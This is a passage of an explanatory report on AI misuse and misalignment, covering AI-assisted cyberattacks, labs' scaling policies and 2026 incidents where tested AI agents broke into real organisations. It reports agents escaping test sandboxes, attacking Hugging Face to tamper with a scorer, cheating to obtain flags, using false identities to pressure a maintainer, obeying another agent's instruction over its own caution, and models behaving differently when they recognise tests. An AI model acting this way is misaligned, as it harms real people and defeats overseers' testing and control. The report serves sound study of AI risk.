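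Other cases involved people with less skill or money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and then sold it. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking activity. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3 per cent of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. These are mostly records of attempts, since a ban doesn't show that anybody was harmed.

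Anthropic's report of September 2026 gives much more evidence of harm. It describes people Anthropic suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put stolen material on a public website to press the company to pay. Other operators, whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected their malware, their AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection.

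People in that report also used Claude to develop weapons. A small freelance team with ties to a Russian university worked on software for drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software on real hardware. A researcher in China built a program for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases.

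Almost all of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, appeared only in a case of illicit copying. So the harm came from models much less capable than the best available, though the best ones also had stronger safeguards.

By the autumn of 2026 people were using AI agents in many attacks that did not depend on a single company's models. The security firm NorForge found more than twenty exposed control panels for an AI hacking system called Cairn, and judged that they were probably connected to malicious activity. According to Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI*, a Greek report that cites Reuters, one hacker had used AI agents to attack over 1,200 company websites and online shops, and more than a hundred of the attacks succeeded. The operation cost about $5,000, or about $50 for each site breached.

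The low cost matters more than the success rate of about 8 per cent. At $4 an attempt, almost anyone is worth attacking, as Brundage and colleagues had forecast for automated phishing.

The breaches may not have been damaging, however. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports what three of the companies told Reuters. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack involved a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins said it was still investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it.

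Governments have confirmed more serious cases. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. The same month, The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covered a warning from CERT-In, India's computer security agency, about AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The FBI also warned that month that criminals had been using an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against companies and governments around the world since at least August. It said the tool let people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

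### How much did the AI add?

No one can compare what happened in these cases with what the same attackers would have done without AI. ShinyHunters and Russian spies were stealing data long before they had Claude. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it has no control group, so its estimates are informed opinion.

Several specialists doubt that AI has changed much so far. Nicholas Butts of Microsoft said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that attackers still get in through vulnerabilities that have existed for years and use AI to do more once they are inside. He thought that state hackers experimenting with AI were "still far away from the best humans". According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), Google's security researchers also found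 that the basic methods had not changed, and that the new tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to spot.

But Google also found a case in which AI turned a newly released software fix into a working attack on the flaw it repaired, without human involvement. Companies often take days or weeks to install a fix, so an attacker who needs only hours has many more targets. AI can make matters worse without beating the best human hackers, because there are very few of them and they can attack only so many companies in a day. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reported that hackers were turning into "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that the main change is how much one person can do.

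The best overall count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Part of the increase may come from greater attention, since investigators now look for AI and journalists like to write about it. Its compilers warn that the list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

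AI's role in the attacks has changed too. The compilers separate cases where AI only assisted a person from those where it did part of the attack itself. AI did part of the attack in none of the 27 cases in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025, and 79 of the 177 in 2026. More attention alone would not obviously raise that proportion, although dramatic cases probably get more coverage.

The strength of the evidence varies from case to case. The compilers consider AI use confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases. In another 110, security firms or agencies inferred it from evidence such as the style of the code, and in the remaining 33 the evidence was thin. Two or more independent publishers reported on only 57 of the cases.

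### Dangerous first, and foreseeable?

For crime and espionage, there is strong evidence that people did real harm with AI that more or less obeyed them, well before superintelligence. The evidence comes from governments, security firms and victims as well as AI companies, and the harm includes stolen records, extortion and unauthorised payments. The evidence that AI made much of this harm possible is weaker. The costs of the NorForge case, the ransomware seller with basic skills and AISI's tests all suggest that it did, but nobody has run a controlled study of criminals.

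For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, there is little evidence that AI has yet made a difference. The only large laboratory trial found a modest effect at most, and it tested models that are now out of date. The newest models may well be more useful, and their developers say they can't rule it out, so another trial is needed to find out. By 2026 AI agents had also started attacks that nobody had ordered, so misuse was not the only danger before superintelligence.

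Some people foresaw the general outline of this by 2015, though the details may not have been foreseeable. Altman, Yampolskiy and the Future of Life Institute all warned of deliberate harm that year, and anyone in the early AI safety groups could have read their warnings.

The details were much harder to predict. In 2015 there was no good reason to expect that programs trained to predict the next word would become able to break into companies. The timing was also uncertain. Apart from the fake pornography that began in 2017, misuse of AI stayed fairly rare for years. Recorded cases did not begin to multiply until about 2023, so a researcher who decided in 2015 to put off work on hacking would have had about eight years.

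It would have been even harder to predict how much AI would help in biology, since specialists got that wrong even when the models already existed. Before Hong and colleagues' trial finished, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of people with only the internet would complete the central tasks, and 27 per cent of people with language models. In fact, 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group and 5.2 per cent of the language model group completed them. Since specialists made errors that large over a few months, nobody can fairly blame writers in 2015 for not knowing the size of the effect ten years ahead.

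But the early writers could have expected a period of misuse before AI became too powerful for anyone to control, even without predicting any particular technology. They couldn't have known how long it would last. The recorded cases already span more than three years, and the period isn't over.

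## Why laboratories and governments turned to biological and cyber misuse

AI companies and governments began writing rules against catastrophic misuse in 2023, when very few attacks using AI had been publicly reported. They were acting on forecasts, and they gave the most attention to biology, where nobody had reported an attack using AI.

### Amodei's three kinds of risk

Dario Amodei, who had worked on both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the malicious-use report, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. On 25 July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He said bias, misinformation and threats to privacy had already arrived. Within two or three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, above all through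 biology. Later, more autonomous systems might escape control and, at the extreme, threaten all of humanity.

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the danger two or three years away, and *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* shows that he focused his short spoken remarks on it too. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models could supply the weapon-making steps that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. The models could supply some, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models without safeguards could supply them all by 2025 or 2026.

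He gave the senators only a rough summary of the study, so outsiders couldn't check the trend he was extrapolating. The three years in his forecast ended in July 2026, and it was still unclear whether he had been right, because neither the laboratory trial nor Anthropic's own tests had shown how much the newest models could help.

Amodei thought long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly, and that it might be best to approach them through nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". This nearly reverses the control-first argument, since he wanted governments to prepare for malicious users first, partly to be ready for the control problem. He did not claim that misuse was worse than losing control.

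Practice at preventing misuse is probably more useful for institutions than for engineers. A government that learns to test models before release, and to stop the ones that fail, could use the same powers against a model that tries to escape. But the filters engineers build to block a terrorist's questions about viruses don't protect against a model with dangerous aims of its own.

### Rules for two dangers

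In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about the risk of catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic defined AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause scaling its models if its precautions fell behind.

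Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Even if nobody wanted to misuse it, a model would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. But Anthropic said it would first work on tests for biological weapons.

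It also excluded other companies' language models from the existing risk, because counting them would allow a race to the bottom. Reflection's later test of Beam lacked this protection because it used a rival model as the baseline.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI said it would release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In 2025 it dropped persuasion as a category and replaced the autonomy category with one for AI self-improvement.

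Governments were making similar lists. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, worried about "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the same time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four "systemic risks" that developers who sign it must always assess for the most capable models.

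In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and how AI could undermine human control. He called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic". *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a government press release from the same day, lists weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control.

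The table shows the order in which each author or group listed the main risks. Its last row covers the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in April 2026.

| Date | Source | Risks in the order listed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei's testimony, on what to test | Misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials; bias and misinformation; escape from control |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Misuse; autonomy and self-copying |
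| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| February 2025 | Kyle's speech | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control |
| July 2025 | European code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation |
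| April 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |

Misuse comes first in every row, but that is weak evidence of priority. Every row also includes AI that escapes control or acts against its makers, or at least abilities that would help it do so. Amodei says explicitly that misuse should have "top priority in testing" because it is both severe and imminent, while the European code treats its four risks alike.

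### Deciding that a model is dangerous

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had not used before. Amodei later explained that the company's measurements had suggested models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold requiring these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. In July OpenAI, as a similar precaution, treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

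The independent trial that summer partly supports the caution, since its pooled result was compatible with a doubling but not a tripling.

Decisions on hacking came later. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) treats the model as the company's first to reach High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level.

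None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for hacking, although criminals and spies had by then used the company's own models to break into organisations. Amodei ranks hacking below biology because it is much less likely to kill people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up. A contagious germ, by contrast, spreads without help once it is loose, while people have to organise vaccines and treatment. He therefore ranks dangers by how bad they could get, which puts biological misuse above hacking even though biological misuse had caused almost no recorded harm and hacking had caused a great deal.

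### What changed in 2023?

One explanation for the turn is that people recognised a risk the field had neglected. Several of those who shaped the new policies had worked on AI safety for years. Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the malicious-use report, co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic based its policy on a framework that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" with Amodei, was developing with the testing group ARC Evals. Allan Dafoe, who had founded FHI's governance programme, went to Google DeepMind and helped introduce its framework in 2024. Jade Leung, who had worked in the same programme, became chief technology officer of the British institute. Jason Matheny, another former FHI researcher and by then head of RAND, raised concerns similar to Amodei's before the Senate in March 2023.

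But Clark and Amodei's careers also show why recognition of the danger can't explain the timing. They had put their names to a long report on misuse in 2018, and OpenAI had cited misuse when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, so they already knew of the danger by 2023. In 2018, however, they had not asked whether AI could help somebody make a pathogen, so for biology there was something new to recognise.

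The arrival of usable systems fits the dates much better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Amodei testified that July. Anthropic's example of a model that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe was "an LLM from 2018". Companies can't measure whether a chatbot helps a terrorist until they have one that can discuss laboratory work, and by 2023 they did. Critics of the earlier work would want priorities to change in this way as the technology changed, but the timing doesn't show whether the earlier writers had planned to change course at that point or simply reacted.

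Politicians also found misuse easier to act on, as Amodei had told them they would. Senators already knew which agencies deal with terrorists, but no agency deals with a machine that has the wrong goals. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), a Reuters story, describes both Democrats and Republicans as alarmed, chiefly about a possible biological attack.

This explanation is strongest for 2025. Ten days after his Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications". His examples were again weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse. Yet in the press release he said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. If both were right, politics changed how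 the government described the work more than the work itself. The institute also continued to fund research on the control problem, announcing a £15 million alignment project that July.

Ease of measurement probably influenced what the rules covered more than the decision to write them. To test for misuse, a company can compare people who have the model with people who don't, and it can safely assume that some people have bad intentions. To test for misalignment, it has to find out what the model itself would do. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of alignment, as Bostrom had warned in 2014.

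Measuring misuse has still proved expensive and inconclusive, and it is possible to measure autonomy. Anthropic's first policy included a numerical threshold for self-copying but none for biological weapons, the opposite of what one would expect if companies focused on misuse because it gave them clear numerical results. By 2026 Anthropic had given up on specifying its tests in advance for any kind of risk, and it now asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

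### One laboratory head weighs both

Amodei set out his own ranking of AI's risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026. He asked readers to imagine advising a government about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 50 million inhabitants more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. His first question was what the geniuses themselves wanted. He then asked what terrorists could do with obedient geniuses, and what a dictator or a company that controlled the whole country could do. Unemployment and other upheavals came last.

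He rejected the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thought its proponents mistook a vague argument about incentives for proof and assumed that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had instead found that models pick up many human-like characters from the text they learn from. He thought this could also go wrong. In one experiment, Claude cheated in training after being told not to, decided that it must be a bad person, and went on to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that it was allowed to cheat because doing so would help them understand its training. He concluded that misalignment was neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but was a real risk that would take serious work to address.

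He then asked readers to suppose that this problem had been solved, the point at which the control-first writers had said people should start to worry about misuse. He argued that the ability and the motive to start a plague rarely go together. Someone able to make one usually has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. An AI that can guide anybody through the work, as technical support talks a customer through a repair, would give the loner a virologist's skill but not the reasons to refrain from using it.

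Some people objected that a search engine could tell people just as much, but Amodei replied that this had never been true of the practical know-how. Others pointed out that companies that make DNA to order could screen what they sell, but he cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that violent people may not want to carry out a biological attack, since it takes months of patience, might infect the attacker and doesn't suit military fantasies. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became possible, but he thought there was a serious risk that, over several years and millions of people, somebody would try.

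Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "likely substantially more" worried about people seizing power with AI than about individual killers. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democratic governments, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. This concern is closer to the human takeover that Bostrom and OpenAI's founders had feared than to the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, none of which is about a government or company taking power. The policy does touch on it by recommending that developers of the most advanced systems restrict what every insider, including the chief executive, can do with them.

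Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He objected to Amodei's description of some people who worry about AI as "quasi-religious", and said the essay played down the central danger by calling it "autonomy risks". He also accused Amodei of writing as though progress would mostly stop once AI reached the genius level the essay describes.

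The complaint that Amodei played down this risk is only partly fair, since he put it first and discussed it at length. The point about progress is harder to answer. His defences include teaching a model good character, looking inside it for signs of deception and monitoring its behaviour. These may work on systems near human level but fail on the far more capable ones that the control-first writers had in mind.

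### Does misuse crowd out control?

MIRI still gives priority to the problem of controlling AI. In December 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), he argued that people should expect to lose control of advanced AI and that governments couldn't rely on the approach of the past fifty years.

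Bourgon made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee two years later (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2025). He called disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and threats to democracy "real and important", but said his subject was something different. He expected that if the world kept racing towards superintelligence with anything like today's methods, people would lose control and humanity would probably go extinct. When a member pointed out that earlier technologies had also caused panic, Bourgon answered that some warnings had been right, as with nuclear weapons, and added that "unfortunately, we're allowed to have many problems at once".

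Bourgon did not dismiss misuse. When another member asked what safeguards could prevent harm before it happened, he wondered whether anyone wanted models that might help somebody make "an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon" to be freely downloadable. He suggested a framework for tracking who can build such systems and deciding what they may do with them, and he wanted developers to publish every model that didn't pose risks of that kind. Bourgon was talking about AI that works well enough to help someone commit murder, whereas Yudkowsky's 2004 joke about al-Qaeda concerned an AI that nobody could control.

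Bourgon objected that measures against misuse don't address the main danger. He thought it made sense to hold developers legally liable for some harms on the way to superintelligence, but that this would not remove the incentive to race for it. A company could block every question about viruses, pass every test for hacking and still build a system that nobody could stop. He also didn't think it would help if one developer or country slowed down while others carried on. MIRI therefore wants governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt the most advanced AI development if they agree to. Because such development depends on specialised chips and enormous data centres, Bourgon thought governments could restrict it without restricting today's chatbots and drug discovery tools.

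Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep its models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one company paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Alexander had made much the same argument about Dr. Amoral in 2015.

Anthropic's remaining commitments give some support to the worry about crowding out. The company still promises to maintain or improve its safeguards against biological weapons, whatever other companies do. For AI that could replace its whole research staff, it promises a programme of security research, monitoring and checks on its models' behaviour, but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. Its firmest commitment therefore concerns misuse, and its weakest concerns the kind of AI that worries MIRI most.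 But this may only reflect what the company knows how to do, since filters for questions about pathogens exist and nobody has a reliable way to align a superintelligence.

Bourgon also praised the British institute, nine months after it became the AI Security Institute. He called it the best-resourced government body in the field and said it was trying to understand the big alignment problems that concerned him. If the new name had pushed out work on control, he would have been among the most likely to complain.

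### Who gains from the fear of misuse?

Other critics think companies exaggerate misuse because doing so helps them. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, Altman and Hassabis of lobbying in a way that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Two years later, when Anthropic reported the Chinese spying campaign, he said people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were scaring everyone with dubious studies.

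There is a conflict of interest here. A company that sells access to its model through its own servers can filter requests and ban accounts, but a developer that lets people download a model can do neither. Strict rules against misuse would therefore burden Anthropic much less than its open competitors. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei named open-source models as one way for bad actors to get powerful AI. Britain's press release about renaming its institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services, so the government was testing Anthropic's models for danger while exploring how to use them.

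The strongest version of the criticism is about evidence. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that risk should be judged by marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. They found that research had not yet measured it well enough for most kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. Anthropic's early policy used a similar comparison, and the large laboratory trial later found less uplift than experts had predicted. Amodei's claim that models may double or triple the chance of success rests on measurements that outsiders haven't been able to repeat.

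But the conflict of interest doesn't show that the fear is false, and some of what Anthropic does is against its commercial interest. Its filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei told the Senate that strict testing might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. The transparency laws that Anthropic backed in California and New York exempt smaller companies. MIRI, which has no model to sell and wants companies like Anthropic to stop racing, agrees with them that some models are too dangerous to publish.

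In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the British institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that AI systems are themselves vulnerable to hackers. On this view, a government that discusses only how criminals and hostile states might use AI can avoid discussing how it plans to use AI itself.

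## Can misuse and misalignment be separated?

The rules companies and governments have written since 2023 mostly list misuse and loss of control as separate risks, and the dispute about their early ranking also treats them as separate. But people classify AI risks in several ways, and none easily fits the incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into real organisations during tests.

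### Where to draw the line

For years, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. A self-driving car crashing because it misread the road was an accident, and a fraudster faking a video was misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels describe only the last step before the harm. Their example was an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

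Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, which focuses on the incentives and competition around a technology. It is most useful when changing one person's behaviour would barely change the danger. For example, if AI made it easier to find a country's hidden nuclear missiles, that country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its machines all worked properly and it only wanted to defend itself.

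Dafoe later helped to write Google DeepMind's plan for developing AGI safely, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes four areas of risk.

1. Misuse: a user intentionally tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
2. Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
3. Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair.
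4. Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault.

They chose these areas because each needs different remedies. A company defends itself differently against a malicious person than against a malicious machine. They warned that the areas overlap and don't cover everything, and they left the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

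The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses three broader groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so an AI that works against its makers belongs to the same group as one that gives wrong answers. DeepMind's scheme separates the two by whether the AI knew it was doing harm.

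### Tests that turned into attacks

In the best-documented cases of 2026, people were testing how well AI models could hack. They told a model to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. They switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see everything the model could do. So the testers ordered an attack, but only on the practice target.

In July, OpenAI tested AI agents on computers it meant to keep off the internet and separate from one another. The tasks were very hard, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that got stuck started sharing information on an improvised message board, looked for help outside their tasks and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called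 these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Most of the agents had already found the right flag by cheating, and they worried that the scorer would reject it. But OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found it, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

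Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth case from January. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a fault in the test environment, which an outside firm had built, left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the firm was Irregular, and OpenAI's models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration in one of its tests.

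At AISI, by contrast, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

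The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents.

### What the investigators blamed

At first, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it. On this view, Claude made a mistake because the testers had given it false information.

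In September Anthropic changed its mind, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to treat it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

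That reclassifies the incidents from mistakes to misalignment in DeepMind's scheme, which distinguishes the two by what the AI knew. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that training has made instinctive, so Claude's biased reasoning would probably count as knowing.

AISI's researchers tested the same question in simulated versions of their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is difficult to call a mistake, although the replays were simulations, so a model that treated the people in them as simulated was right, even when the researchers had told it otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues still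 recommended treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that improved training may have helped newer models do better, while AISI could not rule out that they were being careful because they recognised a test.

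AISI's testers also made mistakes, as some of their instructions prohibited the route to the solution, so an agent that followed them could not succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. AISI didn't think the faulty instructions fully explained the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

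There were also management failures. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant those observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved.

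All these explanations can be true at once, because several changes would probably have prevented each attack. The attacks by Anthropic's models would not have happened if the network had been properly sealed, or if the models had stopped when they saw signs of a real target. Investigators mostly choose a label based on what they want fixed, using "misconfiguration" if they want engineers to repair the network and "misalignment" if they want them to change the training.

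It is also debatable whether these agents had the wrong aims. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task, so the problem was their methods. Many of OpenAI's agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, which was only a stand-in for the hacking skill OpenAI wanted to measure. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem, which he had expected careless but well-meaning builders to cause. OpenAI's systems were far weaker than the one he had in mind, and OpenAI was able to stop them.

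### Cases that are both

If a criminal gang steals a model that does what its user wants, the model will do what the gang wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches would not, in principle. A model with firm values of its own might refuse to help the gang, but if those values were slightly wrong, it might also resist its makers' attempts to correct them. The makers want a model that resists thieves but still lets its makers correct it, so it has to be able to tell the two apart.

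Theft can also start with the AI. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The company then loses control of its model through both misuse by the person and misalignment in the AI.

Another mixed case is the secretly loyal model that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about. If an engineer secretly trains his company's model to serve him, the model is aligned with him and misaligned with everybody else. The definitions that Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use cover this case, because the engineer is acting against the company's intent. They don't cover it if the head of the company gives the order, because they define both misuse and misalignment as harms the developer doesn't want. A takeover by people running an AI company would therefore be neither.

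The opposite can happen when an attacker's agent exceeds its orders. Suppose a gang sends an agent to rob one bank, and when the agent can't get in, it attacks a hospital that uses the same software supplier. Fear of the police might have kept the gang away from hospitals, but it no longer limits the damage. The 2026 tests came close to this, because people ordered an attack on one target and the agents chose others. If criminals had given the same orders, in the kind of campaign that people were already running with AI, the result would have been both misuse and misalignment.

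Agents can also take orders from each other. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. If a human criminal had posted the message, people would call this misuse, but the agent's weakness would be the same, since it accepted an instruction from someone with no right to give it.

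The victim may not be able to tell misuse from misalignment either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face had to close the same security holes whoever was responsible.

### Defences that serve both

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and restricted access against both misuse and misalignment, though these defences work differently in each case. The table compares them and some others.

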